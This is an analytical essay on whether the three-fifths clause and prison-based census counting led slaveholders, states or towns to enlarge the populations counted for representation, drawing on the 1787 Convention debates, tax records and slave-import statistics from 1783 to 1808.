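# Whether Counting Controlled Populations Gave Their Controllers Incentives to Enlarge Them

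## Counting people who cannot vote, and the question it raises

Apportionment is the division of legislative seats among states or districts, usually according to population. The United States Constitution requires a census every ten years, and Congress uses the results to divide the seats of the House of Representatives among the states. The same figures determine how many votes each state casts in the Electoral College, which chooses the president. State and local officials also use the census to draw districts of roughly equal population.

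The census counts residents, whether or not they vote. Children, most prisoners and foreign citizens all count toward the total where they live, though hardly any of them can vote there. The current dispute is over foreign citizens. In September 2026 the Trump administration proposed excluding noncitizens without a green card, the permit for permanent residence, from the 2030 figures used to apportion the House. No earlier census had left out residents because of their immigration status, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports that the Census Bureau had received nearly 150,000 comments, most of them hostile, when the comment period closed on 2 November.

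Unlike immigrants and families, who mostly choose where to live, enslaved people and prisoners are controlled populations, meaning groups of people or other minds whose number, location and conduct someone else largely decides. The controller is whoever can enlarge, move or hold such a group, such as an owner, an importer, a town, a legislature or a company. When the group counts towards seats, some place or person gains seats, votes or political weight from its presence, and that gain is a representational credit. Since the credit grows with the group, controllers might have had a reason to enlarge it. Whether any of them acted on that reason is a historical question, but it would become a practical one for digital minds (minds run on computer hardware that may have interests of their own and that an owner could copy) if a law ever counted them.

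### Two counting rules

The three-fifths clause of 1787 used one count to apportion both House seats and direct taxes, the federal taxes that Congress divided among the states. *The Impact of the Three-fifths Clause on Representation* (2021), from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, reprints the clause, which counted "the whole Number of free Persons" in each state plus "three fifths of all other Persons", meaning slaves. The free persons included servants bound for a term of years and excluded "Indians not taxed".

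Congress had already proposed the three-fifths ratio in 1783 as a rule for sharing common expenses, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Population and Constitution-Making, 1774–1792* (2022). Southerners then wanted slaves left out of the count, since including them would have raised the Southern states' bills. Once seats were at stake, the two sides switched positions, and the Southern states wanted every slave counted. The phrase "three-fifths of a person" is misleading, as Commonplace's *not three fifths of a person* points out. The clause's defenders maintained that slaves were fully human, a position that gained their states seats. The fraction reduced the count of the enslaved population as a group, and enslaved people had no say in choosing representatives.

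Virginia had the most to gain from the three-fifths clause. In *The Three-Fifths Rule and the Presidential Elections of 1800 and 1824*, Rosin (2018) gives Virginia's free population in the 1790 census as 454,983 and its counted population under the clause as 630,560, which implies about 292,600 enslaved people. In April 1792 Congress set the ratio at one representative for every 33,000 people counted, ignoring remainders.

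| Who counts | Virginia's counted population | House seats at one per 33,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Free people only | 454,983 | 13 |
| Free people and three-fifths of slaves | 630,560 | 19 |
| Everyone | about 747,600 | 22 |

So at the ratio Congress used, six of Virginia's nineteen seats came from people who had no vote. Rosin argues that a Congress with no slaves in the count would have picked a more generous ratio, between one seat per 25,000 people and one per 30,000, which would have given Virginia 15 to 18 seats. But other large states, such as Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, would also have gained seats, so Virginia's share of the House is the better measure. Virginia held 19 of 105 seats, or 18.1 percent, and would have held between 14.5 and 15.3 percent under any of Rosin's alternative ratios. The clause therefore made Virginia's share about a fifth to a quarter larger than its free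 population alone would have.

The usual-residence rule is an administrative rule that determines where a person is counted. The Census Bureau's criteria for the 2020 census, published in the Federal Register (2018), define usual residence as "the place where a person lives and sleeps most of the time". The Bureau traces the idea to the first census act of 1790 and acknowledges that a person's usual residence is not always their voting residence. Prisoners live and sleep in prison, so the Bureau counts them there. Before adopting the criteria, it received 77,887 public comments on prisoners, and it kept the rule even though 77,863 of them asked it to count prisoners at home instead.

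Other readings were open to it. The Bureau has for decades assigned many soldiers and officials stationed overseas to their home states, and in 1992 the Supreme Court accepted that residence may include an "enduring tie" to a place, as the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) recalls. That document is the proposal for 2030, and it would still count prisoners at the facility, according to Kajstura (2026) of the Prison Policy Initiative, a campaign group. Critics call the result prison gerrymandering: officials draw districts from counts that place prisoners at the prison, and the prison's neighbours get extra political weight. (Many states now correct for this in their own districts.)

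Anamosa, a small town in eastern Iowa with a state penitentiary, became the standard example. Its council had four wards of about 1,400 people each. The Anamosa Gazette (2005) reported that after the 2000 census, Ward 2 contained 1,321 prisoners and 58 other residents. Nobody ran for the ward's seat in the 2005 election, and Danny Young won it with two write-in votes, from his wife and a neighbour. Wagner (2008), in *New York Times profiles Anamosa Iowa*, quotes the newspaper's estimate that voters in the ward had about 25 times the political clout of voters elsewhere in town. The prisoners benefited little. Young's predecessor, who had held the seat for twelve years, told the Gazette that no inmate had ever contacted him.

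### Power is one claim, incentive another

Arguments about these rules tend to conflate two claims. The first is that the credit gave controllers, or their neighbours, power they would not otherwise have had. Simple division is enough to establish this for Virginia and Anamosa. John Quincy Adams, then secretary of state, made a strong version of the claim in his diary in 1820, writing that "this slave representation has governed the Union". Historians still dispute how far the power reached. Many hold that Thomas Jefferson owed the presidency to the credit in 1800, while Rosin thinks the answer depends on which ratio Congress would have chosen without it.

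Even if all of that is true, it does not show that the credit led controllers to enlarge the group. According to the John Marshall Center's *Pop Civ 3*, Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania objected in 1787 that counting slaves would encourage the Southern states to import more of them. The power controllers gained is easy to show from a census table, but the question here is whether they enlarged the group to gain it, which depends on their motives.

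A windfall is a credit that a controller receives but that did not influence the controller's decisions. Anamosa's lopsided ward looks like a pure case. The town had not sought it, because Iowa law requires cities to draw wards from federal census data, as Prison Policy Initiative's *Three cities say goodbye to both wards and phantom constituents* explains. Young, the main beneficiary, had never meant to run. When the 1990 census produced a Ward 2 with 1,157 inmates and 122 free citizens, the city administrator treated it as a problem. *1 man, 1 vote not true in new Anamosa ward* (Adney, 1991) reports that he suggested having three wards, or five, or electing the whole council at large. The town abolished its wards in 2009.

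People can also enjoy a windfall and want to keep it. For *Prisons and City Elections*, Russell (2009) interviewed Gene Fraise, an Iowa state senator with two prisons and more than 2,000 inmates among his 53,000 constituents. Fraise said "I like those numbers" because they kept his district small. This gave him a motive to defend the counting rule, but it is not evidence that he ever tried to bring more prisoners into the district.

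### Four ways to raise a count

A controller who does want a larger count has four means of getting one.

Of the four methods, only creating or importing people adds to the total population under control. Slave ships and births among the enslaved both did this. It is also the slowest and most expensive method.

Moving people raises the count in one place and lowers it in another. Prison administrators routinely move prisoners for their own reasons. Kajstura writes that nearly three-quarters of prisoners change facilities before they go home, and that administrators make the decision. A town that receives a prison grows in population, but the country's total stays the same.

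Redrawing a boundary doesn't require anyone to move. Anamosa's prisoners would have been in the same cells if the prison's ward had been twice as large, or if the prison had been in no ward at all. A legislator who already draws the boundaries will find redrawing one much easier than building a prison.

Misreporting changes only the recorded population. John Adams saw the danger in 1774, when the colonies had no reliable figures, and noted that "it will not do in such a case, to take each other's word". Modern counts still contain errors, though accidental ones. Kajstura found that the 2020 census put at least one prison or jail in every state in the wrong place, and a few of these held hundreds or thousands of inmates.

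A politician who redraws a boundary to take in a prison wants credit for its inmates in the population count, but has not added anyone to the controlled population. Where easier ways of gaining that credit are available, a controller interested only in power has little reason to enlarge the population.

### What an incentive needs

Extra representation can work as an incentive only if it goes to whoever decides how large the counted group will be. In Anamosa it went to 58 residents of one ward, while state courts and prison officials decided how many men the penitentiary held. Slavery is less clear-cut because planters both bought slaves and dominated Southern politics, although the representation went to the state and the planters bought slaves as private individuals.

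The gain in representation must also be large compared with the person's other gains and costs. At one seat per 33,000, with each enslaved person counting as three-fifths, Virginia needed 55,000 more enslaved people to be sure of one more seat. A planter who bought ten added six to the state's count, or 1/5,500 of a seat, and shared that gain with every other voter in Virginia, while the labour of the ten went to the planter alone. The same count could also raise the state's share of any direct tax. On these numbers, representation could hardly have influenced an individual buyer. A legislature deciding whether to permit imports at all was better placed to gain seats this way, since it acted for the whole state and could affect thousands of arrivals at once.

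Small additions sometimes give a state another seat. New York's counted population in 1790 was 331,591, just over the 330,000 it needed for a tenth representative. Without its 21,324 slaves, it would have had nine. But nobody could have aimed at that threshold, because Congress argued over the ratio for months after most of the returns were in, and a different ratio would have changed every threshold.

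Finally, the credit has to come soon enough to matter. The census that began in 1790 first affected the House in March 1793, and someone brought into Virginia in 1791 would not have been counted until 1800. When Anamosa's council approved its new wards in 1991, the prison held 1,385 men, 228 more than the census had recorded. The extra men could not add to the ward's weight until after the 2000 census, and only if the prison still held as many by then. A town or a legislature may be willing to wait that long, but a trader with a cargo to sell or an official with an election next year probably is not.

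### Telling an incentive from a windfall

To test for this incentive, we have to estimate what the controller would have done if the group had not counted toward representation. No one can observe that directly, but several kinds of evidence bear on it.

Stated motives are the most direct evidence and need the most care. A statement by a buyer, town council or legislator that gives representation as a reason for wanting more people is good evidence. An opponent's accusation that they have this motive is much weaker evidence, though it shows that contemporaries had noticed the possibility. Silence is hard to interpret because people may hide a discreditable motive. It is more informative when they had reason to list every advantage they could think of, as in a private letter urging a colleague to support a scheme.

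The timing of increases can test for this motive without relying on what controllers say. If they want to benefit from the count, they should add more people just before a census than just after one. That pattern would be hard to explain by cotton prices or crime rates. Its absence would be weaker evidence, because an owner or town that expects to keep the group for decades will benefit at every later census and need not rush for the next one.

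Researchers can compare places to see whether controlled populations grew faster where counting them added to their controllers' representation than where it did not. If they grew just as fast without the added representation, other causes were enough to explain the growth. The places have to be alike in whatever else drives growth, which for slavery means mainly crops, prices and death rates. Such a comparison can rule out a large effect more easily than a small one.

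The last kind of evidence is how people behave after the credit ends. If a town still wants its prison once the prisoners have stopped counting towards its districts, then jobs or something else must be reason enough. This test is possible for prisons, because states have changed their counting rules while continuing to imprison people. It isn't possible for American slavery, because the three-fifths clause stopped applying only when slavery was abolished, so slaveholders never lost the seats while keeping their slaves.

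## The argument of 1787 and 1788 that counting slaves would reward importing them

The delegates who wrote the Constitution met behind closed doors in Philadelphia from May to September 1787. Historians know their debate over counting slaves mainly from the notes of James Madison of Virginia. In these notes, three delegates predict that counting slaves would encourage the slave trade. A fourth, Rufus King of Massachusetts, objects to letting states import people without limit and then gain seats for them.

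William Paterson of New Jersey made the prediction first. According to Madison, in *Monday, July 9*, Paterson called slaves property and asked why the national government should represent them when their own states did not. He also opposed "such an indirect encouragement of the slave trade", but did not explain how the encouragement would work. Paterson had another reason to attack the count, because his small state stood to lose influence under any rule based on population. Madison proposed a compromise that would have based seats in the first house on the number of free inhabitants and seats in the second on the whole population, including slaves.

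Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania took up the point two days later, as extracts in Teaching American History's *Debates in the Constitutional Convention* show. He said he had to do injustice either to the Southern states or to human nature, and he chose to do it to the Southern states. He could never "give such encouragement to the slave trade" as counting slaves toward seats would provide. The Convention rejected the three-fifths ratio that day by six states to four, although one of the six, South Carolina, had just voted to count slaves in full. It accepted the ratio on 12 July, after tying direct taxes to the same count.

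By August the delegates had a complete draft, which barred Congress from ever banning or taxing slave imports. Madison's notes on this part of the debate appear in *Debates in the Philadelphia Convention Over the Foreign Slave Trade* (2025), from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC). On 8 August King said he had not fought hard earlier against counting slaves because he hoped the concession would make the South more willing to strengthen the national government. But he said he could never agree to let slaves "be imported without limitation" and then be counted towards seats.

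Morris spoke next and made the prediction outright. He said the Southern states would be free to import more Africans and would even be "encouraged to it", because every increase in their slaves would give them more weight in Congress. He moved to count only free inhabitants and lost by ten states to one. The vote is a poor guide to how many delegates believed him, since Roger Sherman of Connecticut considered representation a settled question and James Wilson, from Morris's own state, thought the motion premature.

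On 21 August Luther Martin of Maryland made the argument more briefly. He said that since five slaves would count as three free men in apportioning seats, a clause protecting slave imports would leave "an encouragement to this trafic". John Rutledge of South Carolina replied that he did not see how the section could encourage importation, but Madison's notes do not record any answer from him about the seats.

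Morris and Martin attributed the incentive to different controllers. Morris's most vivid example was a man from Georgia or South Carolina who sails to Africa, seizes people and ends up with more votes than a citizen of Pennsylvania. But that man would not have received an extra vote himself. His state would have gained part of a seat, which he would have shared with neighbours who had never bought a slave. Martin's later version is more careful because it places the incentive with the states, which could receive all the added representation. In *Genuine Information V*, which he published in January 1788 while campaigning against the Constitution, he reported the objection that seats for slaves would "make it the interest of the States" to continue the trade.

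### The ban on banning imports

The final Constitution barred Congress from prohibiting the importation of slaves before 1808 and capped any federal duty at ten dollars a person. This strengthened the argument because it left the decision with the states that would receive the seats. If Congress could have banned the trade, a state's wish for more seats might have had no effect. Sherman acknowledged on 22 August that Congress would use such a power if it had one, though John Dickinson of Delaware doubted that it would do so immediately. Under the clause, any state that wanted more slaves could admit them for twenty years, and the next census would add three-fifths of the survivors to its count.

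The August draft that King and Morris attacked protected the import of slaves more strongly than the final clause did, since it set no end date and allowed no tax. On 24 August a committee proposed ending the protection in 1800. The next day Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina moved to change the date to 1808, and the Convention agreed by seven states to four. Madison objected that twenty years would "produce all the mischief that can be apprehended" from the liberty to import. In September Rutledge secured a ban on amending the import clause before 1808.

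According to CSAC, the import clause became the most controversial of the slavery provisions once the public saw the text. In New York, an opponent of ratification writing as Brutus linked it to the three-fifths clause. *Brutus III*, published on 15 November 1787, complained that the slave states could go on importing slaves until 1808, and that for every cargo they were "to be rewarded by having an increase of members" in Congress.

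This sentence has become the best-known form of the objection, but it claims less than Morris did. Brutus says that the states would receive a reward, which could be a pure windfall, and does not predict that they would import more people to get it. Brutus objects that the Constitution would give political power to people who were doing something wicked, and that objection holds whatever their motives were.

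### What the Southern delegates said they wanted

Southern delegates gave two main reasons for counting slaves, wealth and security. Pierce Butler of South Carolina held that money was power and that states should have weight in proportion to their riches. He said a slave's labour in South Carolina was as valuable as a free man's in Massachusetts, so the two should count equally. On security, Pinckney did not want slave property "exposed to danger" under the new government, and Butler said on 13 July that the Southern states wanted assurance that nobody would take their slaves away. These delegates wanted votes to protect their hold on the slaves they had, whereas Morris predicted that they would seek more slaves to increase their votes.

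The reasons they gave for the trade were economic. Pinckney told the Convention that South Carolina and Georgia "cannot do without slaves", while Virginia would profit from a ban because it had more slaves than it wanted and their price would rise. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut likewise said that slaves multiplied so quickly in Virginia and Maryland that raising them cost less than importing them, while planters in the "sickly rice swamps" further south depended on new arrivals. Pinckney and Rutledge also argued that Northern shippers would gain, since more slaves would produce more goods to carry.

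None of these speakers cited extra seats as a reason to import slaves. This is weak evidence that they lacked that motive, because they were trying to win over Northerners who feared it, and admitting it would have hurt their case.

Appeals to Southern readers are more useful because the seats were a selling point in the South. Commonplace quotes a writer called An American, who addressed Virginia's ratifying convention in May 1788. He told the delegates that Virginians would enjoy the power of "five votes and a half for 168,000 slaves". The 168,000 was already three-fifths of his count of slaves, and it comes to 5.6 seats at 30,000 people per seat, the lowest ratio the Constitution allowed. He was praising the representation Virginians would receive for slaves they already held. He did not suggest in this passage that they enlarge that number, and Virginia had already prohibited slave imports.

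Pinckney came closer to making the connection in January 1788. He told colleagues that some critics of unlimited importation had complained that South Carolina's influence would grow as slaves made the state harder to defend. So at least one leading defender of the trade understood that imports brought political weight. But he was reporting an objection, and did not offer it as a reason to buy slaves.

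The vote on extending the import clause to 1808 also fits badly with the idea that the demand for imports came from a desire for seats. Virginia, which had the most to gain from the three-fifths clause, voted against the extension, while South Carolina and Georgia voted for it. These votes match the need for labour that Pinckney and Ellsworth described. They do not rule out representation as a weaker incentive, since Virginia's counted population could grow through births without imports.

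### Taxes as a counterweight

Defenders of the Constitution also answered that a state that gained seats by adding people would owe a larger share of any direct tax, because one count governed both. The classic statement of this argument is in Madison's *The Federalist 54*, published in a New York newspaper on 12 February 1788. Madison argued that states would have "an interest in exaggerating their inhabitants" if the count decided only seats, and an interest in understating them if it decided only taxes. With both at stake, the two interests would "controul and ballance each other".

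Madison was writing about misreporting in the census, not importation. Tying both seats and taxes to the count discourages misreporting much better than it discourages importation. A state that invents a slave gets only seats and a tax bill, so it has no reason to invent one if the two are of similar value. A real slave also provides labour. If that labour is worth more than the tax, the tax will not stop anyone from importing slaves, even if it cancels the whole value of the seats.

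Critics of slavery partly accepted that direct taxes would offset the reward for importing slaves. Martin reported the view that counting slaves for taxes was proper because it had "a tendency to discourage slavery". Some Southerners also worried about the taxes. William Goudy of North Carolina did not wish to be "represented with negroes", especially if that increased his burdens. The size of the offset depended on how often Congress would levy direct taxes and how large they would be.

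Morris thought the national government would hardly ever levy direct taxes. On 8 August he said it was "idle to suppose" that it could reach directly into the pockets of people scattered over so vast a country. He expected it to rely on duties and excises. Yet Morris had proposed the link between taxes and seats on 12 July. Twelve days later he asked the committee drafting the Constitution to remove it, saying he had only meant it "as a bridge to assist us over a gulf". The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Springer v. United States* (1881) that the gulf was the share of representation that the Southern states claimed for their slaves.

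Wilson was just as open about the purpose. On 12 July he suggested that people might take less offence if the text counted slaves for taxes and then tied seats to taxes, since "the end would be equally attained". Paterson, by then a Supreme Court justice, gave another account in his 1796 opinion in *Hylton v. United States*, a case about a tax on carriages. He recalled that the direct-tax rule "was made in favor of the southern states". They had many slaves and large tracts of poor, thinly settled land, and the rule limited how heavily Congress could tax either. None of the three men described the link as a restraint on slave imports.

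After the Convention had tied direct taxes to representation, Charles Pinckney, another South Carolina delegate, moved to count slaves in full. He said this should please the North, because taxes would "keep pace with representation". Only South Carolina and Georgia supported him. Their delegates were willing to accept a larger share of any direct tax in return for more seats, so either they valued the seats highly or they expected few such taxes.

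If they expected few direct taxes, they were right. Parrillo explains in *A Critical Assessment of the Originalist Case Against Administrative Regulatory Power* (2021) that the framers meant to rely on import duties in ordinary times and keep direct taxes for emergencies such as war. Import duties brought in more than 90 percent of early federal revenue. The Supreme Court's list in *Springer* contains five acts that laid a direct tax on the states before slavery ended.

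| Act | Emergency | What it taxed |
|---|---|---|
| July 1798 | Conflict with France | Houses, land and slaves |
| August 1813 | War of 1812 | Land, houses and slaves, by value |
| January 1815 | War of 1812 | The same, at $6 million a year |
| March 1816 | Aftermath of the war | The same, for a smaller sum |
| August 1861 | Civil War | Land and buildings only |

Congress levied only one direct tax, of $2 million, in the years when the Constitution protected slave imports, and that tax could hardly have discouraged a state from importing. The House Committee of Ways and Means, which proposed it in *Additional Revenues*, wanted to divide the sum among the states "on the basis of the last census", which was the census of 1790. A slave brought to Charleston in 1795 would therefore have added nothing to South Carolina's bill.

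Slaveholders did pay a tax on each slave, which the Maryland State Archives gives as 50 cents in 1798. But Congress had fixed each state's total in advance, so taxing slaves, as the Supreme Court noted in *Springer*, reduced the tax on real estate while the Treasury received the same amount. The tax was a small cost to an individual buyer. The state as a whole gained the seats, and another slave added nothing to its tax bill until there was a new census and another direct tax.

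Because the same count set each state's share of the tax and its seats in the House, dividing the $2 million tax by the 105 seats gives an estimated price of about $19,000 per seat. That is slightly too high, because remainders were dropped in allotting seats but counted in the tax. A state paid this once in two decades but held the seat in Congress after Congress over the same period. The tax did not recur nearly as reliably as the representation, as Madison's balance needed it to.

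### The value of one cargo

*A Republican Federalist, no. 5*, published in January 1788, warned that fifty thousand slaves would have a representative. This figure assumes one seat for every 30,000 people counted. Congress chose a ratio of one seat per 33,000 in 1792, which raised the number of slaves needed for a seat to 55,000.

A ship that landed 200 enslaved people would have added three-fifths of that number, or 120, to a state's count for apportionment. At 33,000 people per seat, that was about 0.4 percent of a seat, so a state needed 275 such ships to gain one member. Brutus's claim that a state would be rewarded "for every cargo" is true only in that each cargo added a small fraction of a seat.

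The people who paid for the cargo would have received almost none of this fraction. In a state with 20,000 voters, each voter's share of the gain would have been about one 5.5-millionth of a seat, whether or not the voter had bought anyone. By the same arithmetic, the cargo would have added less than $70 to the state's share of the 1798 tax if the census had counted it in time. Neither the seats nor the tax would plausibly have determined whether a trader sent a ship to Africa.

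Even these figures overstate the gain, because they assume that everyone who landed was still alive at the next census. Where planters imported people to replace those who had died, as Ellsworth said they did in the rice swamps, an arrival might only keep the count from falling. The credit per person could also shrink, because Congress could raise the number of people behind each seat. On 8 August Madison and Sherman had persuaded the Convention to treat one seat per 40,000 people as a maximum, so that the House would not have to grow with the population for ever, and the final text used 30,000 in the same way.

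The calculation is different for a legislature. A state that admitted 5,500 people a year between one census and the next would, if they all survived, gain a seat in the House and with it a vote in the Electoral College. In a House of 105 members, one seat is a little under one percent of the votes. A legislature deciding whether to open its ports could reasonably consider this gain, which the state would not have to share with others. The arithmetic is therefore consistent with Martin's version of the prediction, which concerned the interest of states, but not with Morris's picture of the slave trader with extra votes.

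Even for a state, importing slaves was a slower way to gain seats than securing the three-fifths clause. The clause gave Virginia six extra seats for people it already held. To gain six more through the slave trade, Virginia would have needed to import 330,000 people, more than its entire enslaved population at the time. The Southern delegates therefore had good reason to spend their effort in July on the counting rule.

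### Witnesses with a case to make

Most of the people who predicted that the count would encourage imports were trying to defeat the Constitution or a proposal for it. Paterson was defending the small states, Martin left the Convention early and fought ratification, and Brutus was campaigning against the Constitution in the press. Morris is harder to discount because he supported the Constitution in the end, but he too was bargaining. On 22 August he proposed sending the import clause to a committee along with the disputes over export taxes and shipping laws, so that the North and South could make a deal covering all of them. Accusing the other side of standing to profit from the slave trade was useful in these political fights whether or not the accusation was accurate.

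Their testimony does establish that the connection was obvious at the time. The three-fifths ratio entered the debate on 11 June, and within a month a delegate had warned that it would encourage the slave trade. South Carolina's delegates heard the warning repeatedly, and Pinckney passed on a version of it. If a legislature later admitted more slaves, its members could have known that this would affect their seats. No speech from 1787 or 1788 can show whether they cared.

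These men were also forecasting. Under the Articles of Confederation, which governed the union until 1789, each state had one vote in Congress regardless of its population. No state had ever gained a seat by importing people, so neither side could cite an example.

One piece of evidence from the old arrangement counts against the prediction. Charles Pinckney told the Convention on 21 August that whenever anyone had proposed extending the powers of Congress, South Carolina had "expressly & watchfully excepted" the importation of slaves. The state was therefore protecting its slave trade when a larger population would not have brought it any extra votes. The three-fifths clause did not create South Carolina's demand for this protection, though it could have added to it.

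## Slave imports into the United States from 1783 to 1808

South Carolina's delegates defended the slave trade in Philadelphia in August 1787, although their own state had banned slave imports on 28 March that year. The ban was part of a law about the recovery of debts, and it covered imports by land and sea for three years. Butler (2018), in *The End of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, explains that slave ships had returned to Charleston, the state's main port, in the summer of 1783, soon after the war with Britain ended. A burst of speculation followed and brought the state's economy close to a crash.

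South Carolina passed its earlier ban on slave imports before the three-fifths clause existed, so that ban cannot show how much the state valued extra seats. The law that replaced it is better evidence. On 4 November 1788, less than six months after South Carolina ratified the Constitution, the legislature prohibited imports until 1 January 1793. The Constitution required a census within three years of the first meeting of Congress, which was due in March 1789. Under the old ban, the ports would have reopened to slave imports in March 1790, perhaps in time to add people to the first count. The new ban kept them closed until after the deadline for the first census.

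The legislature justified the ban in the preamble by saying the old law had been "inadequate to the relief of the distresses of the people". Cabot writes in *Why may not our country be enriched by that lucrative traffic?* that legislators wanted to stop planters in the back country, the state's upland interior, from worsening the credit crisis by buying more slaves. The legislature then extended the ban six times, keeping it in force until December 1803.

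Most states had banned slave imports before the Constitutional Convention met. Only North Carolina and Georgia still allowed them when the Constitution took effect, and both banned them within ten years.

| State | Ban | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | March 1787, for three years | Debt after the war |
| South Carolina | November 1788, until January 1793 | Debt |
| South Carolina | Six extensions, until December 1803 | Fear of slave revolt, from 1792 |
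| North Carolina | 1794 | Fear of slave revolt |
| Georgia | 1798 | Probably fear of slave revolt |

The fear of revolt came from the slave uprising of August 1791 in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that is now Haiti. Several thousand refugees reached American ports during the 1790s. Many were slaves or free people of colour, and state officials suspected them of planning new revolts. Cabot attributes the closures of 1792 and 1794 to this fear. He describes it as the dominant argument against imports in South Carolina and Georgia from 1791 onwards, so it probably motivated Georgia's ban as well.

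Luther Martin had reported the warning that counting slaves toward seats in Congress would give states an interest in continuing the slave trade. In South Carolina, planters wanted to import slaves, but the legislature banned the imports even though the state stood to gain seats from them. Each time it renewed the ban, the legislature put concerns about debt or safety ahead of a larger population count.

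Slaveholders also had a financial reason to keep the ports closed. Smith, in *The Black Vomit in Charleston*, an article on yellow fever and the slave trade, points out that scarcity held up the value of the slaves coastal rice planters already owned. Each new cargo added a small fraction of a House seat to the state's representation but lowered the value of these planters' slaves.

### How many people arrived

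Estimates of the number of arrivals usually come from SlaveVoyages, a database of slave-ship voyages. Statista's *Estimated annual number of slaves who embarked on ships in Africa* reproduces the SlaveVoyages yearly estimates for mainland North America, which cover people who came directly from Africa and survived the crossing.

| Year | Arrivals | Year | Arrivals | Year | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
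| 1783 | 916 | 1792 | 2,605 | 1801 | 569 |
| 1784 | 4,980 | 1793 | 954 | 1802 | 1,552 |
| 1785 | 4,413 | 1794 | 289 | 1803 | 2,317 |
| 1786 | 805 | 1795 | 2,061 | 1804 | 9,717 |
| 1787 | 715 | 1796 | 4,790 | 1805 | 10,917 |
| 1788 | 1,014 | 1797 | 2,215 | 1806 | 17,100 |
| 1789 | 826 | 1798 | 619 | 1807 | 28,892 |
| 1790 | 366 | 1799 | 3 | 1808 | 931 |
| 1791 | 371 | 1800 | 480 | | |

These figures clearly show the effect of the bans. Imports were high in 1784 and 1785, then fell. They rose again while Georgia was the only legal importer, and almost stopped after Georgia closed its ports. About 99,500 people were imported from 1783 to 1807, two-thirds of them from 1804 on.

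McMillin (2004), in *The Final Victims*, arrived at a much larger total for the same 25 years, which Cabot gives as 170,000. The historian Philip Curtin had estimated 92,000 in 1969. McMillin and SlaveVoyages have similar figures for the rush between 1804 and 1807, with McMillin counting 67,000 people reaching South Carolina and SlaveVoyages counting 66,626 reaching the whole mainland. They disagree about everyone else, roughly 103,000 people by McMillin's estimate and 33,000 by the database's.

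Part of the gap arises because the yearly series leaves out people whom traders brought from other American colonies, mostly in the Caribbean. SlaveVoyages lists those voyages separately in *The Intra-American Slave Trade Database*. The omission matters less in South Carolina than in smaller markets because most captives who reached the state came on ships from Africa. This may be why the two totals agree so well for Charleston.

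McMillin also searched American public and private papers for voyages that earlier scholars, who relied mainly on European documents, had missed. SlaveVoyages allows for missing voyages by estimating that there were about 41,000 Atlantic crossings, of which it has records of about 36,000, but McMillin thinks the records of the American trade are much less complete than that. He also followed ships to New Orleans, which was not American until 1803. People who landed there before then could not have added to any state's count.

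### Imports before the censuses

Imports did not rise before either of the first two censuses. In the SlaveVoyages estimates, they were lower in the three years before each census than in the three years after it.

| Census | Arrivals in the three years before | Arrivals in the three years after |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 2,555 | 3,930 |
| 1800 | 2,837 | 4,438 |

The United States imported an estimated three enslaved people in 1799, the last full year before the second census. State bans on the trade explain most of this low number, but the legislatures that passed them stood to gain House seats from more imports. Georgia closed its ports to the trade two years before the census, after a decade in which it could have imported as many people as its planters would buy.

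Georgia gave up little representation. Two more years of imports at the 1796 rate would have added about 5,700 to the state's counted population, or a sixth of a House seat. South Carolina gave up somewhat more through its long ban. If mainland imports had stayed at their 1784–85 level through the 1790s, another 33,000 people would have arrived by 1800. Counted at three-fifths, with 33,000 people per seat, they would have added 0.6 of a seat. A gain this small could easily matter less than a debt crisis or the fear of a revolt, even to legislators who cared about it.

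McMillin's higher total would change the conclusion only if the extra arrivals were concentrated before the censuses. That seems unlikely, because many must have been brought in illegally, and smugglers had nothing to gain from the count.

### South Carolina reopens the trade

By late 1803 no state permitted slave imports. On 17 December, South Carolina's legislature repealed its ban with immediate effect. According to the SlaveVoyages estimates, Charleston received more people from Africa over the next four years than the whole mainland had received in the previous twenty.

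The demand for slaves came mainly from cotton growing. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, spread quickly after the early 1790s and made the crop profitable in the back country. Planters could also grow cotton on a smaller scale than rice. Smith cites estimates that the back country's population rose from 111,000 to 167,000 between 1790 and 1800, while the coast's did not change. Back-country planters bought slaves secretly through Georgia until 1798, when that supply ended too.

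Cotton had increased support in the legislature for repealing the ban on slave imports before anyone knew Louisiana was for sale. Until 1801 so few members favoured reopening the trade that the assembly did not record individual votes. By 1802 the back country's representatives thought they had enough support to try, for the first time since 1791.

In April 1803, France agreed to sell Louisiana, including New Orleans, to the United States. Charleston was well placed to supply the territory with slaves because it was the only American port that already had a direct sea link with New Orleans. Its merchants joined the cotton planters in pressing for the repeal of South Carolina's ban on slave imports. Morgan (2025), in *Final Controversies over the US Slave Trade, 1803–1807*, describes the prospect of Charleston supplying Africans to buyers as far away as New Orleans and Natchez, but finds no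 consensus among politicians that this was desirable. After the repeal, South Carolinians continued to dispute whether the trade should stay open.

Planters and merchants had reason to hurry before 1808, since hardly anyone doubted that Congress would ban the trade once it could. A reference article from ABC-CLIO attributes the surge to planters who wanted to add to their labour supply before then. Arrivals rose every year, and 43 percent of the four-year total came in 1807, which fits this explanation. Some Charleston merchants waited months into 1808 to sell the last people they had imported, hoping that prices would rise.

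Andrew Fagal thinks federal law enforcement also contributed to the repeal, according to an account of his research by Monticello, the museum at Thomas Jefferson's former home. An act of 1803 made it a federal crime to break a state's ban on the slave trade, and Jefferson's administration increased prosecutions that year. Planters who could no longer rely on smugglers probably had more reason to want a legal trade.

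The imports can be explained without supposing that anyone was thinking about House seats. Cotton explains the demand for enslaved people, and Louisiana helps explain the timing of the vote to reopen the trade. The 1808 deadline explains the speed of the imports that followed.

### Shugerman's political explanation

The legal historian Jed Shugerman argues in *The Louisiana purchase and South Carolina's reopening of the slave trade* (2002) that there was also a political motive. In his account, the Purchase led South Carolina to repeal its ban on importing slaves, and the state's politicians gave up "immediate financial and electoral interests" for "more distant sectional benefits". If he is right, this is the closest any American state came to importing slaves for political power.

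Coastal planters profited from the scarcity of slaves, so by voting for imports they lowered the value of the slaves they already owned. They presumably also weakened themselves electorally, because more slaves would speed the growth of the back country, whose representatives were already challenging the coast in the legislature.

Smith quotes Shugerman as saying that the coastal politicians wanted to "lay the foundations for a stable, thriving slave system in the west", and adds that they aimed to spread Southern political power. So the benefit Shugerman has in mind is a larger slaveholding region with more weight in national politics. South Carolina would have shared this benefit with every other slave state.

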